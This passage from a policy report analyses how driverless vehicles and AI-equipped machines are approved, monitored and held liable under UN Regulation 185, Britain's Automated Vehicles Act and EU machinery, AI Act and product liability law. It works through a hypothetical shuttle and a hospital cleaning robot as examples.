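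Mutual recognition makes countries depend heavily on the authority that grants an approval. In January 2026 the Swiss delegate asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British delegate replied that they applied only to the authority granting it, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A country could therefore have driverless cars on its roads without employing anyone able to reassess them, and manufacturers have some incentive to apply to the least demanding authority.

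In the United States, NHTSA sets vehicle standards and relies on manufacturers to certify their own compliance, while states decide who may test and operate driverless vehicles. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) attributes fragmented regulation to this division.

The global regulation changes none of this by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 treaty should start its national procedure for adopting some or all of the text, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts that the United States almost certainly will not adopt the regulation. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead. UN working papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) show that the agency is taking comments until 31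 July 2027 on possible chapters, including safety management, safety cases and work zones. China is further along and is basing more detailed national rules on the global text.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, supported the global regulation but objected to much of its content. It told NHTSA that reviewing a safety case before deployment amounts to type approval, which the agency has neither the legal power nor the staff to carry out. Federal law also requires vehicle standards to be objective and measurable, and a safety case, as a written argument, is neither. The legal objection looks sound for vehicle standards, but the Alliance itself suggests that NHTSA could require safety cases through an ordinary regulation and audit them after deployment. Consumer Reports (2026) wants some kind of independent assessment,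 because otherwise a safety case is only the manufacturer's word that its vehicle is safe.

Regulation 185 will enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, so no authority could approve a vehicle under it in 2026. The formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) went to governments on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Reports disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said in June that they would do so in roughly a month, ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July, and CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) expected late 2026 or early 2027.

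The June vote established the global regulation immediately, but the regulation binds manufacturers only in countries that write it into national law.

### The safety threshold

The draft's general requirement is that an automated driving system perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The system must also be free from unreasonable safety risk. A competent and careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver, so Waymo's crash comparison would not be enough on its own to show that a system meets it.

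The rules do not quantify the phrase. The Alliance objects that nobody can currently measure it, and Consumer Reports, which wants tougher regulation, makes almost the same complaint. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept, without presuming that any approach is better than another. One company might therefore model a careful driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds, and another a driver who takes 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the second driver travels about ten metres further before braking, so some collisions that the first company must count as avoidable would count as unavoidable for the second company.

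One of the draft's more specific requirements is that after a collision, the vehicle must stay where it is until a "road safety agent" directs it to move. The Alliance points out that help can take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. But the rule would have kept the Cruise car in San Francisco from moving off again.

The drafters relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026. The main reason is the number of possible situations. If a crossing pedestrian's behaviour, the weather, the light and seven other conditions can each take five values, there are about 9.8 million combinations. An authority can stage only a few of them, and if it publishes the list, engineers can tune their software to it. Uber's software might well have passed a staged test before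 the Tempe crash. The European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles similarly add a manufacturer's safety documentation to the tests because the systems are so complex.

Giving up fixed tests makes it harder for an authority to reject a vehicle. A manufacturer cannot easily dispute a failed brake test, but an authority that doubts a safety case has to explain what is wrong with it, usually to people who know the vehicle far better.

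### One manufacturer's application

A company might seek approval for an eight-seat driverless shuttle between a railway station and a university. The shuttle would use mapped roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. The company would have to set out these limits as the shuttle's operational design domain. The process below follows the draft of January 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), later changes were largely editorial, though some affected data recording and what a vehicle does when it cannot continue.

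The authority audits the company's safety management system, asking, for example, who can stop a release, how engineers report a hazard and what happens when a supplier changes a sensor. Uber would have failed this audit in early 2018. Even a thorough audit cannot show whether the shuttle will detect a cyclist. The Alliance complains that the draft does not specify how often audits take place, what qualifications auditors need, or whether one country must accept another's audit.

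The company has also simulated 100,000 pedestrian crossings, and the authority must decide whether the simulator is accurate. It can check by repeating some of the runs on a track. If the simulator predicts that the shuttle stops from 50 km/h in 20 metres, but it needs 23 on the track, any simulated stop with less than three metres to spare might have been a collision in reality. The draft also calls for information about the qualifications of the people who run the simulation tools, which the Alliance considers excessive. It would rather have authorities judge whether the outputs are reliable, and a comparison with track results is better evidence of that than staff qualifications.

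On a track, testers can stage dangerous situations with dummies, while tests on public roads expose the shuttle to ordinary traffic. The authority can then run its own confirmatory tests, although the global regulation makes these optional for each country. The Alliance suggests auditing the manufacturer's tests instead, which would cost less but would remove one of the few pieces of evidence that the manufacturer did not choose.

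The authority assesses the safety case as its last step before approval. In September 2026, British officials noted that some requirements in Regulation 185 lack assessment instructions, and that some assessment instructions correspond to no requirement. Guidance on interpreting the text may help, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the guidance's possible adoption date, after the regulation is due to take effect.

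### A safety case for the shuttle

A safety case consists of claims, the arguments for them and the evidence behind those arguments. A real one has many layers of claims, but this invented fragment supports a single claim.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its operational design domain, the shuttle can stop for any pedestrian standing in its path in plain view |
| Argument | It always detects such a pedestrian at least 40 metres away, and needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h |
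| Evidence | Brake tests; 400 track runs with dummies; 100,000 simulated crossings, corrected after comparison with the track |
| In-service data that would defeat the claim | On a wet November evening, the shuttle first detects a pedestrian in a dark coat at 18 metres, although she has been in plain view for much longer |

If the pedestrian in the last row steps back onto the pavement, nobody is hurt and the event does not appear in crash statistics. But if she had stayed in the road, the shuttle would have hit her at about 28 km/h, given 18 metres, half a second to react and firm braking. The brake tests are still valid, but the argument fails because the shuttle does not always detect people at 40 metres.

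The company could improve the sensors, lower the shuttle's speed on wet nights or take wet nights out of the operational design domain. It could also replace the claim with a weaker one about a rate, such as at most one late detection in 10,000 encounters. A single late detection would not disprove this claim, but the company would then need about 47,000 encounters to support it with 95% confidence. Manufacturers have good reason to prefer rates because no sensor is perfect. An authority should still check whether the company stated the rate before or after the first failure.

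### The Nimrod objection

People who set out to show that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. The best-known example of this confirmation bias in a safety case comes from Britain. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air pipe and that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger.

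BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had finished that safety case only about two years before the accident, leaving roughly 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some thirty years, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

Bias can also affect a test programme, because engineers can choose tests they expect to pass. Safety cases are more exposed to it because the same company usually chooses the claim, the argument and the evidence. Haddon-Cave proposed calling them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who use the equipment do more of the work on them. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. Other engineers have proposed listing possible reasons why a claim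 might be false, called defeaters, and recording the company's answer to each.

Regulators most often choose independent review as the remedy. The UN draft requires it, but the Alliance notes that the draft does not say whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers, and it also asks who is responsible if a reviewer approves a safety case and somebody is later hurt. Hiring an outsider does not guarantee a sound review. The Ministry of Defence hired the company QinetiQ as independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ's work.

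The most useful safeguard for the shuttle would be to have the company write down, before approval, what operating data would lead it to withdraw each claim. Engineers may still be biased when they set these thresholds, but they could no longer change them after seeing the results.

### Monitoring and reporting after approval

Under the UN rules, the company must keep checking its claims once the shuttle carries passengers. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the aim as an early warning that a system in use is behaving differently from the one that passed its assessment.

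Under the draft, as Consumer Reports summarises it, a company promptly notifies the authority of critical occurrences, follows up within a short period with reports on critical and significant ones, and describes wider trends in periodic reports. The thresholds for reporting include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance calls them too broad because they might cover somebody buying a bandage at a pharmacy, or a car that cannot move because a minor knock has damaged a sensor. Too many trivial reports could hide the serious ones, but an authority can sort the reports it receives more easily than it can discover events that nobody reported.

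Some occurrences are reportable even without a crash. Under proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, these would include performance limitations that affect a vehicle's ability to drive within its declared domain and present an unreasonable risk. The shuttle's late detection would probably qualify, as would driving past a stopped school bus. A related proposal in GlobalAutoRegs gives a garage's failure to follow the manufacturer's repair instructions as an example of a reportable maintenance problem.

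The company can report a late detection only if it looks for one. The European Commission has therefore tested measures of danger that do not require a crash, using driving records that contain 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the measure ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time.

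That is good enough to track a fleet but far too weak to judge single events. Suppose an alarm based on such a measure catches 80% of crashes and wrongly flags 20% of normal stretches, and one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash. The alarm would raise about 25,000 false alarms for every crash it catches. A sudden rise in alarms after a software update could still be worth investigating.

Consumer Reports also wants companies to report how far their vehicles have driven. To assess the shuttle's claim, the authority would need the number of encounters with pedestrians as well.

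### Data storage

Each vehicle must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records safety-related data for investigators and for monitoring. According to Sidley, the draft requires manufacturers to make the data retrievable through an electronic interface, use standard formats and supply the information needed to interpret it. This would have helped in San Francisco, where outsiders depended on Cruise's own tools, and in Florida, where they depended on a hacker's skill with a Tesla computer.

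GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a May 2026 proposal, revised before the final vote, to require camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, these images would have covered the whole period from the first radar detection, 5.6 seconds before impact. In San Francisco, they would have shown the Nissan hitting the woman and most of the dragging, which would have been enough for an investigator to ask what happened next. They would not have shown the Cruise car's final stop, 8.8 seconds after it hit her.

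Images do not show how the software interpreted them, and in Tempe the interpretation mattered more. Newer designs make that interpretation harder to record. Japan warned in October 2026 about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. These systems may have no separate label such as "pedestrian" to store, and their decisions can be difficult to reproduce or trace to a cause.

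According to the Alliance, the draft gives "authorized entities" access to the data without saying who they are. The Alliance worries about privacy and police searches, while an injured pedestrian's lawyer would instead worry about whether they count as an authorized entity.

### Software updates

The shuttle company changes its detection software in response to the late detection. The authority approved the old version, so it has to know what the change affects. An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 156, requires manufacturers to track updates and go back to the approval authority when an update affects an approved feature.

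A good safety case makes this decision easier by showing which tests an update affects. This update does not change the brakes, so the brake tests still count. The track runs and simulations tested the old detection software, so the company has to repeat them. Boeing did not check its evidence this way with MCAS.

Repeating the full approval after every update would delay repairs, including safety repairs. The Alliance wants to avoid full re-approval for small changes to the operational design domain. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that regulators check how a manufacturer manages its AI, from training data to change control, so they wouldn't have to re-approve every updated model. This would be quicker, but it relies heavily on procedure, and Boeing had also followed the established certification process. For software that decides when to brake, an authority would do better to combine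 such an audit with a sample of its own tests on the new version.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Approval under the UN regulation would show that the shuttle's design is acceptable. Under Britain's Act, the shuttle also needs a separate authorisation to drive itself on the country's roads. The Secretary of State for Transport can grant this only if the vehicle can travel autonomously, "safely and legally". The Act also requires ministers to publish safety principles. These must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard worded almost the same way in the UN regulation. They must also aim for safer roads overall.

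Under the Act, a vehicle counts as autonomous only if nobody has to watch it and be ready to intervene immediately. Neither Tesla's Autopilot nor Uber's test car with Rafaela Vasquez at the wheel would qualify, so the Act would have done little to help divide the blame in those two crashes.

Every authorised vehicle needs an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. This will often be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. If the vehicle travels with nobody on board ready to take over, it also needs a *licensed operator*. The shuttle's self-driving entity might be a software firm, and its operator might be a local bus company, which would clean the sensors and rescue stranded passengers. The bus company might be at fault if the shuttle failed to detect a pedestrian because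 of a dirty lens, but if the lens was clean and the software misread the image, the software firm would probably be at fault.

Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey, with a person on board who can take over. The Act calls this person the *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, they generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and for driving once the car has properly handed back control.

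If an authorised vehicle breaks traffic law or drives dangerously, the Secretary of State can fine the company, order it to correct the problem or compensate those affected, or change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Secretary of State could change an authorisation to impose a partial restriction, like the one California imposed when it barred Waymo from freeways.

The Act also provides for statutory inspectors, who investigate incidents to reduce future risk. Their role expressly excludes establishing blame or liability. They can enter premises and seize evidence, so they do not have to depend on a company's willingness to share its logs, as the NTSB partly did in Tempe.

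The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or to give it false information. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 if the offence leads to death or serious injury. Each company must also nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it supplies and who can also be prosecuted. At Cruise, a manager who could be prosecuted would have had a strong reason to ask the engineers what they knew before the crash report went out.

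The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but most of it takes effect only when ministers make further regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport brought forward pilots of driverless taxis and bus-like services to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme in the Act. It scheduled the full system for the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody will know before then how well the authorisations, operator licences and sanctions work.

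### Who does what

| Function | UN Regulation 185 | United States | Britain's Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the vehicle before use | National approval authority | Manufacturer, with permits in some states | Secretary of State |
| Answering for how it drives | Manufacturer, for the approved design | Depends on state law | Authorised self-driving entity |
| Running it without a driver | Left to each country | Operator, under state rules | Licensed operator |
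| Monitoring it in use | Manufacturer, reporting to the authority | NHTSA, largely from company reports | Secretary of State, who must publish annual reports |
| Investigating accidents without blame | Left to each country | NTSB | Statutory inspectors |

The UN regulation separates the company that builds the vehicle from the authority that approves it, because a company is badly placed to find faults in its own safety case. The American system leaves both jobs to the manufacturer. This gets new vehicles onto the road faster and makes one company clearly responsible, but the first independent assessment may come after a crash.

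Britain also separates developers from operators, because good software cannot make up for a neglected sensor. Its inspectors' role is separate from that of the officials who authorise vehicles, partly so that witnesses will speak freely and partly because an accident may result from a bad authorisation. The NTSB could criticise Arizona's lack of oversight after the Tempe crash because it had played no part in that oversight.

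However, dividing responsibility creates new gaps. In October 2026, British officials considered whether a supplier could obtain approval for an automated driving system alone, before a carmaker installs it. This would avoid reassessing the same software for every car model, but the officials warned that the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The Tempe car had such a gap between Uber's system and Volvo's emergency braking.

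## European law applied to one hospital robot

An indoor robot in the European Union comes under general product laws, not the United Nations rules or Britain's Act, which cover road vehicles. The Machinery Regulation covers its design, the AI Act covers some of its software, and the Product Liability Directive determines when its manufacturer must pay for an injury.

Suppose a German company builds a 200-kilogram robot that finds its own way around a hospital at night and washes the floors. A neural network trained on photographs of corridors detects people and obstacles in the robot's camera images, and the robot stops when something is in its path. The company freezes the network before sale, so the robot does not learn while it works, but engineers send it improved versions of the network over the internet.

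| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | The company sells the robot to a German hospital |
| August 2027 | The company installs a new version of the detector |
| 14 September 2027 | At 5:40 a.m. the robot hits a patient who is walking with a drip stand; she falls and breaks her hip |
| May 2029 | The patient sues the company |

### Who checks the design

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, a corrected date according to IBF Solutions. Before selling the robot, the company must assess its risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and remove or reduce them. It must then compile a technical file, declare that the robot conforms to the regulation, and attach the CE mark. A list in Annex I determines whether the company itself may assess the robot's conformity.

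| Type of machine | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Not in Annex I | The manufacturer |
| Annex I, Part B | The manufacturer, if it follows official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise an outside body |
| Annex I, Part A | Always an outside body |

Part A has six categories, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. Another covers safety components that use machine learning to ensure safety and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The last covers machines with built-in systems of the same kind.

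The regulation does not define that phrase. Cristal Standards (2025) asks whether it covers only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also the far more common systems that learn only during training. The narrow reading fits the words better, because a frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image, but the broad reading fits the purpose of the list. The EU can put a machine in Part A because standards are missing or because existing methods of assessing risk are uncertain for a new technology, and both reasons apply to a frozen network whose rules no engineer wrote.

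The answer affects more than the choice of assessor. Only control systems with self-evolving behaviour have to record their safety decisions, and the AI Act classes the detector as high-risk only if the robot needs an outside assessment. A company that adopts the narrow reading could therefore avoid the outside assessment, the record-keeping and the high-risk classification. A cautious company would hire an outside body anyway, because if the narrow reading proved wrong, it would have sold the robot unlawfully. The rest of this example assumes that the detector counts as self-evolving.

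The outside body can examine one specimen and its technical file, much as a vehicle authority does in type approval, and leave the company responsible for making sure later units match it. It can instead approve and audit the company's whole quality system, or inspect every robot individually.

Any of these could miss the detector's weakness. By the 3/*n* formula, 300 staged encounters without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of one in 100, so a robot that meets 100 people a night might fail about once a night. If nobody in the test pushes a drip stand, the result is also weak evidence about people who do.

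Official standards could specify such tests, but those for AI in machinery are not ready. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must still assess risks against current technical standards and should take account of the latest science to limit their liability.

### The records the law requires

Under the Machinery Regulation, the company must keep the technical file for at least ten years. A national authority can ask for the source code if it needs the code to check that the robot complies. The robot must collect evidence of any change to its software, whether legitimate or not.

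The regulation also requires two logs. One records interventions in the robot and the versions of its safety software, and must remain available for five years after each upload. The other records data on the robot's safety-related decisions, which the robot must retain for one year.

The regulation does not specify how much detail the decision log needs. One robot might record only that it decided to keep moving, while another might also record that it had mistaken a person for a shadow. That is roughly the difference between levels 3 and 4 on the IEEE 7001 scale. In both cases, the drafters intended the data for regulators rather than injured patients, since the data exist "exclusively" so that the company can show a national authority that the robot conforms.

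### What is left of the AI Act

In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) interpreted the European Commission's proposed AI Act as, in effect, an auditing scheme. Companies would assess a high-risk system before sale and then monitor it throughout its life. Mökander and colleagues wanted stronger safeguards for companies' self-assessments, and they wanted verifiable criteria to replace vague concepts.

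The final AI Act kept both parts, and the robot would have had to comply with it as well as the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this on 27 July 2026. It exempts high-risk AI in machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and requires the Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

| AI Act duty | Position for the cleaning robot |
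|---|---|
| Risk management, training data, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy (Articles 8 to 15) | Commission must carry over by August 2028 |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Commission must carry over by August 2028 |
| Keeping documents for ten years (Article 18) | Not on the list, but the Machinery Regulation already has a ten-year rule |
| Keeping logs (Article 19) | Commission must carry over by August 2028 |
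| Duties of the hospital as operator (Article 26) | Not on the list |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Not on the list; the Machinery Regulation's procedure applies |
| Post-market monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Commission must carry over by August 2028 |

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, the company therefore needs no separate assessment under the AI Act. The machinery amendment came at short notice and was long contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) reports that the amendment followed intensive lobbying by Germany and by companies including Siemens and ASML, and that Chancellor Friedrich Merz personally pushed for it.

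The official reason for the change is that the two laws might overlap. The AI Act already reduced that problem by letting a manufacturer of such products cover the AI requirements within its existing assessment. The manufacturer would still have had to follow two sets of rules, however, and the European standards for the AI rules were late. The drawback of the change is that it leaves a gap before the AI duties apply. On the AI Act's original schedule, the duties for AI in products would have started on 2 August 2027, six weeks before the accident.

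The Commission also has to put the new rules in an annex on how to design and build machines, which is an awkward place for a rule about how a company behaves, such as a deadline for reporting an injury.

### Duties while the robot is in use

The AI Act still applies directly to lifts. A lift in the same hospital, with an AI system that keeps its doors from closing on people, therefore shows what those duties will look like from August 2028. Under the amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), if the lift's AI is high-risk, the manufacturer must collect and analyse data on the AI's performance for as long as it is in use. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance on planning this monitoring, with an optional template.

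The lift's manufacturer must report a serious incident, which includes serious harm to a person's health, as soon as it establishes a link to the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten days if somebody has died. It can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. Switching on the damaged Tesla's computer in Florida also risked affecting a later inquiry.

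Under the AI Act, the hospital is a "deployer" and must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. Both the hospital and the manufacturer must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

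The cleaning robot's manufacturer has looser duties in September 2027. If the company has reason to believe that the robot does not conform, it must correct the fault, and it must inform the authorities immediately if the robot is also dangerous. This duty depends on the company's own view of its product, so a company that blames the patient might report nothing. If the AI Act's deadline applied, it would start when the company learned of the injury, so a company that heard about the broken hip on 15 September would have to report by 30 September.

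The Machinery Regulation places no comparable duties on the hospital because it regulates manufacturers, importers and distributors. Member states may set their own rules to protect people while a machine is in use, so the hospital's obligations come mainly from national law. The 2026 changes are weak here because no EU rule for AI in machinery will require the hospital to name somebody to watch for staff ignoring the company's manual. If the manual says to keep the robot out of dimly lit corridors, a night manager who ignores it can make a well-designed robot unsafe.

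### The patient sues

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026. Liability is strict, as in the Florida case against Tesla, so the patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove carelessness.

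The directive counts software as a product in its own right. If the company bought the detector from another firm, the patient could sue that firm as well as the robot's manufacturer. A robot is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court can consider the robot's foreseeable use, any ability it has to learn after sale, and the needs of the people it is meant for. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the hospital cannot use it to recover its own losses.

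Suppose the company says the patient stepped out of a doorway just in front of the robot, while she says she was walking towards it down an empty corridor. The robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 0.8 metres to stop. Even a perfect detector could not have prevented the collision if she appeared 0.6 metres away, but the robot should have stopped easily if she was in view from five metres. Investigators could use the decision log to determine which account is correct.

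To obtain evidence from the company, the patient must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible. A medical report and a nurse's statement might be enough. The court must then require the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Besides the log, she might ask for test results on people with drip stands and the engineers' notes on the August update. The court can protect trade secrets and order the company to present the material in an understandable form.

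The directive also helps her through presumptions, which the court treats as true unless the other side disproves them. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect. A fall after a robot fails to detect somebody would almost certainly qualify.

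### When the log is gone

The patient sues in May 2029, 20 months after the accident. By then, the decision log may lawfully have disappeared.

| Record or time limit | Minimum period | Date in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Logs under the AI Act, for comparison | Six months | March 2028 |
| Robot's safety decisions | One year after collection | September 2028 |
| Patient's right to sue | Three years from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable | September 2030 or later |
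| Software versions, including the August update | Five years after upload | August 2032 |
| Technical file | Ten years after sale | March 2037 |

The surviving records would show which version of the detector the robot was using and how the company had tested it, but not where the patient was standing.

The effect on her case depends on how the decision log disappeared:

| What happened to the log | Effect in court |
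|---|---|
| The company discloses it | No presumption from the log; both sides argue over its contents |
| The company has it but fails to disclose it | The court presumes a defect |
| The robot could never record what the law required | The court presumes a defect |
| The robot deleted it after one year | No automatic presumption, but the patient can ask for one because her case is too hard to prove |
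| A technician erased it after two months | Uncertain; national courts would have to decide |

A robot that cannot record is presumed defective because the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats missing logging equipment as a breach of safety rules. It is less certain whether the presumption applies when a robot has lawfully deleted its log. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a company can argue that it no longer has a log that the law allowed the robot to delete. That argument is probably right. Oddly, a company would then face a presumption of defect if it kept the log and withheld it, but might not if its robots deleted their logs on the first permitted day.

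Even after lawful deletion, the patient can rely on another presumption. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. According to the preamble, a claimant in a case about AI does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. The nurse's statement that the corridor was empty, or a record of similar collisions elsewhere, could show that a defect is likely.

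The company would then have to disprove the defect without the log. If the patient did step out of a doorway, the log was the best evidence of it. Deleting records early is therefore risky for the company, because a missing record hurts whichever side has the burden of proof.

The patient may also have to ask the hospital. The Machinery Regulation requires the robot to retain its decision data but does not require the company to keep a copy. If the only copy was on the robot, the company can say that it never had the log. The directive's disclosure rule does not apply to a hospital that is not a defendant, so national procedure would decide whether she could get the log from the hospital. The hospital might be reluctant to help, because she could sue it for negligence under national law.

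Even if the log survives, the company might object that the Machinery Regulation reserves it "exclusively" for showing authorities that the robot conforms. The patient could reply that the directive covers any relevant evidence, with no exception for such logs. Her argument looks stronger, because "exclusively" describes why the robot must keep the data and does not forbid a court to read them. Courts have not yet decided the question.

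### The company's defences

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The company might say that the detector worked in March and that the August update introduced the defect. The directive rules out this defence if the defect comes from software that the manufacturer still controls, including updates, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The preamble makes an exception when the owner does not install an update that the manufacturer has supplied. The five-year log of software versions would show whether the hospital's robot had the update.

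The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the robot. This "development risk" defence depends on what was knowable, not on what the company's engineers knew. It would probably fail here, since the company could have found the weakness by pushing a drip stand in front of the robot. The defence has a better chance when a network fails on a rare combination of light, clothing and posture that nobody had reason to test.

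The company cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the hospital. Suppose her losses are €60,000, and the court finds the hospital two-thirds responsible because it ran the robot in a dim corridor. She can still collect the full €60,000 from the company, which may then try to recover €40,000 from the hospital under national law. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own 33% share of the compensation. A European court can still reduce the patient's award if she was partly at fault, for example because she was looking at her phone.

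### Which countries have adopted the directive

Each of the 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that less than four months before the deadline, only three had done so.

| Progress in the survey | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft legislation prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
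| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since passed its law. The Bundestag, its parliament, scheduled the vote on the bill for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release confirmed that week that it had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The new rules cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria will probably miss the deadline. Its public consultation ended on 12 November, and on 4 December parliament still had no government bill (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

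The delays matter to patients because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a member state turns it into national law. If the robot had hit somebody in a country that was still late, the older national rules would largely govern the case, although judges would have to interpret them in line with the directive as far as possible.

The new laws will also differ, even though the directive is meant to make them uniform. Finland will still not allow the development risk defence, so a company there would be liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered. Finland and Sweden also plan to word the "excessive difficulties" test less strictly, and Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences could encourage claimants to sue in the country whose courts suit them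 best.

### Objections from companies and claimants

Companies object to the cost of following these laws, and the EU partly agreed in its 2026 changes, acknowledging that late standards and missing assessment bodies had made the AI Act more burdensome than it expected. A small robot manufacturer has to pay for an outside assessment and years of record-keeping before it knows whether the robot will sell.

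Disclosure worries companies even more. Reed Smith warns that courts may order a company to compile and explain its evidence, not just hand over existing files. Many member states do not protect a company's messages with its in-house lawyers from disclosure. An engineer who fears that a frank note about drip stands will reach a courtroom may decide not to write it, which would make the next robot less safe. The limits on disclosure partly address this objection because they protect trade secrets and prevent a claimant from searching through everything, but they rightly do not protect embarrassing test results.

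Limited storage is a weak reason for keeping the decision log only briefly. If the robot writes 10 kilobytes a second for eight hours a night, it produces about 105 gigabytes a year, and three years of data would fit on an ordinary portable drive. There is a better case for deleting video, which would need far more space and, more importantly, would show patients in their nightclothes.

Claimants complain of the opposite, that technical complexity still favours the manufacturer. The patient has to make her claim plausible before she sees any of the company's evidence. She then has to pay somebody to interpret that evidence, and if she stood to win €15,000 for a broken wrist, an expert on neural networks could cost more than that. The company already employs people who understand the detector and can use them to rebut every presumption.

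The presumption for difficult cases is also weaker than it seems. It requires the patient to show that a defect is "likely", a term the directive does not define. If "likely" means more likely than not, the presumption adds nothing in courts that decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, because a patient who meets that test has already proved the defect. It helps much more in courts that normally require greater certainty.

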